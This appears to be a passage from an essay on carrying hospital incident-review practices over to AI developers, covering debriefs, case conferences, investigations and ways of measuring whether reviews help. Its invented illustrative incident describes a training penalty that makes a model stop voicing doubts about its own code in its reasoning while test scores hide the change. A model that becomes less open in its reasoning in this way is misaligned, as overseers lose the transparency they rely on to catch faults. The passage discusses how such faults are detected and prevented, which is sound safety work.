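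Owning equity could plausibly discourage an AI developer's staff from reporting problems. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) suggests that staff may censor themselves when they all gain from a release or a rise in the company's value. An engineer who delays a launch may cost her friends money, which is seldom true of a nurse who reports a wrong dose. The paper recommends anonymous reports, private interviews and a clear explanation of what confidentiality agreements cover.

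Outsiders mostly have to judge a company's culture by its documents, and a good written policy doesn't show how managers react to bad news. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored 8 of 12 developers at 10% or lower for risk culture, and found that commitments to let staff speak up varied widely. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) gave failing grades to xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral. According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), all three were among the four companies that didn't answer the institute's survey, so their grades may partly reflect how little they disclose.

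### Sorting the practices

| Practice | Does it carry over? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Same-day debrief | Readily | The people and the logs are at hand, and the team can try again soon |
| Authority for anyone to stop work | Readily | A false alarm costs some hours of computing |
| A named owner and date for each action | Readily | It doesn't depend on understanding the model |
| Routine checks of ordinary records | Readily | Developers already store transcripts |
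| Regular case conference | With changes | Some failures are hidden, so it should also examine runs that seemed to go well |
| Just culture | With changes | It can protect staff, but a promise of immunity doesn't make a model's account reliable |
| Root cause analysis | With changes | A model's behaviour may have several causes, which replays can test |
| Checklists and fixed limits | With changes | They can become outdated with each new model |
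| Confidential reporting across the industry | Lacks a precondition | Few companies train the most capable models, so a report could identify its author |
| Frank written records of harm | Lacks a precondition | Plaintiffs can demand them in a lawsuit |
| Judging safety by the accident rate | Lacks a precondition | Nobody has agreed how to count incidents, and there is little history to compare with |

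Most of what AI developers lack is legal and institutional. In *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) found no widely adopted system for tracking AI near misses, although mature hazardous industries have such systems. A company can still track its own near misses. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) recommends making reporting easy, protecting people who escalate concerns, and routinely turning reports into new tests and rules.

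### One fault, reviewed three times

This incident is invented to illustrate how the practices could fit together. A developer is training a model to write software. At six on Monday evening, an engineer adds a small penalty for long answers. It should apply only to the final answer, but it applies to everything the model writes, including its reasoning. By Tuesday the reasoning is 40% shorter and test scores haven't changed. Someone posts a chart of the drop as good news, since shorter reasoning costs less to run. At ten on Wednesday morning, a researcher reading a few transcripts notices that the model has stopped mentioning doubts about its own code. The lead engineer stops the run at eleven, 41 hours after the change.

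The developer holds three reviews:

| | Same-day debrief | Fortnightly case conference | Investigation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Someone stops a run or restores an earlier version | The date, whether or not anything has gone wrong | A fault recurs, harms outsiders or may have reached a released model |
| Participants | The four people involved | Training, testing, security and product teams | Two investigators from other departments and one from outside the company |
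| Facilitator | An engineer from another team who appraises none of them | A trained moderator who controls no team's budget | A lead investigator who reports to the board |
| Records | Settings, logs and both versions of the model | A one-page timeline for each case | A year of reward settings, interviews and the release schedule |
| Main questions | What did we expect, what happened, and when could we have noticed? | Who else has seen this, and what prevented it elsewhere? | Did the model's conduct change, or only what it wrote? Why was the mistake possible? |
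| Corrective action | A second person checks what the penalty covers (weak) | Software pauses a run that leaves its predicted range (intermediate) | The scoring software can no longer read the reasoning (strong) |
| Owner | The run's lead engineer | The head of monitoring | The head of training, who controls the budget |
| Check that it works | 24 hours after the restart | After six weeks | After 90 days |

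The debrief starts at four that afternoon and lasts half an hour. The facilitator asks the researcher to speak first because she is the most junior. The engineer who made the change says he expected answers to get about 10% shorter. He hadn't thought about the reasoning, because the setting was called "output length". The colleague who posted the chart says a 40% drop looked like a bonus. Nobody had written down how large a change would be suspicious. The team keeps a copy of the faulty version for study and restarts from Monday's version. Having a second person check is a weak safeguard, but it is the best they can arrange that evening.

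The next conference covers this case, two near misses, one success and a run picked at random. An engineer from another team recognises the fault, having corrected the same mistake in a small experiment in March. She told nobody then because it had done no obvious harm. The success comes from a team that had predicted in writing that a change would shorten answers by 5 to 15%. When answers shrank by 30%, the team looked for a fault and found it within 20 minutes. The attendees therefore ask for a written prediction with every change to the reward, and for software that pauses the run when the result falls outside the predicted range. This is only an intermediate action because somebody still has to choose a sensible range.

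The company had used data from the March experiment to train a model that customers now have, so investigators also examine the case. They restart two copies of the model from Monday's saved version and train them for 41 hours, one with the fault and one without. They then give both copies 500 programming tasks that each contain a hidden defect. Suppose the faulty copy mentions the defect in 22% of tasks and the other copy in 60%, but both fix it equally often. The penalty has then made the model less open without making it worse at programming, and ordinary test scores would not have shown the change. If the faulty copy also fixed fewer defects, the company might have to withdraw the released model. Two training runs can differ by chance, so the investigators should repeat the comparison if they can.

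The investigators also find that the setting is older than the company's practice of having models write out their reasoning. When someone built it, models wrote only their answers. They recommend storing the reasoning where the scoring software can't reach it, which protects future runs even if an engineer misunderstands the setting again.

Ninety days later, a tester plants ten versions of the fault in small trial runs. If the new safeguard blocks all ten, the result is encouraging but not conclusive, because a safeguard that blocks only three-quarters of such faults would still block all ten about one time in eighteen.

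### Telling whether the reviews help

A developer could track four measures, but each could mislead:

| Measure | Sign of improvement | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat incidents | The same fault returns less often | Reviewers can make an old fault look new by describing it more narrowly |
| Share of strong actions | More fixes work without anyone having to remember them | Teams relabel weak actions, or make strong fixes to trivial faults |
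| Time to detection | Staff find faults sooner | Undiscovered faults don't count, and discovering an old one worsens the average |
| Reports per team | At first, more reports | A target encourages trivial reports, and a later fall may mean either safety or silence |

Suppose a company found each of nine faults within a day. It then improves its search and finds a tenth that is 210 days old. Its average time to detection rises from one day to about 22, even though the company has become better at finding faults. The median stays at one day, so the company should report the median and list the slowest discoveries separately.

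Reports from people matter even with automated monitoring. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of AI cloud services in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. They also point out that there is no settled rule for whether a recurring failure counts as one incident or many, so a company should choose its own rule before counting.

A company could check whether competition is weakening its reviews by comparing the share of agreed actions that are strong in the month before a launch with the share in other months. It could also have an outside body survey its staff anonymously, using the questions from the American hospital survey. If many more people said they report mistakes than said they challenge a superior, the company would know that rank was part of the problem.

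As with hospital conferences, these figures can't show that the reviews caused an improvement. A better test would introduce the reviews to teams in random order and plant harmless faults in every team's trial runs, so the company would know how many there were to find. Suppose six teams hold reviews, six haven't started them yet, and each team gets ten planted faults. If reviews raised the share of faults found from 50% to 70%, the test would have only about a three-in-five chance of detecting the difference, and less if some teams are better than others. Several developers could run the same test and pool their results without telling one another what the faults were.
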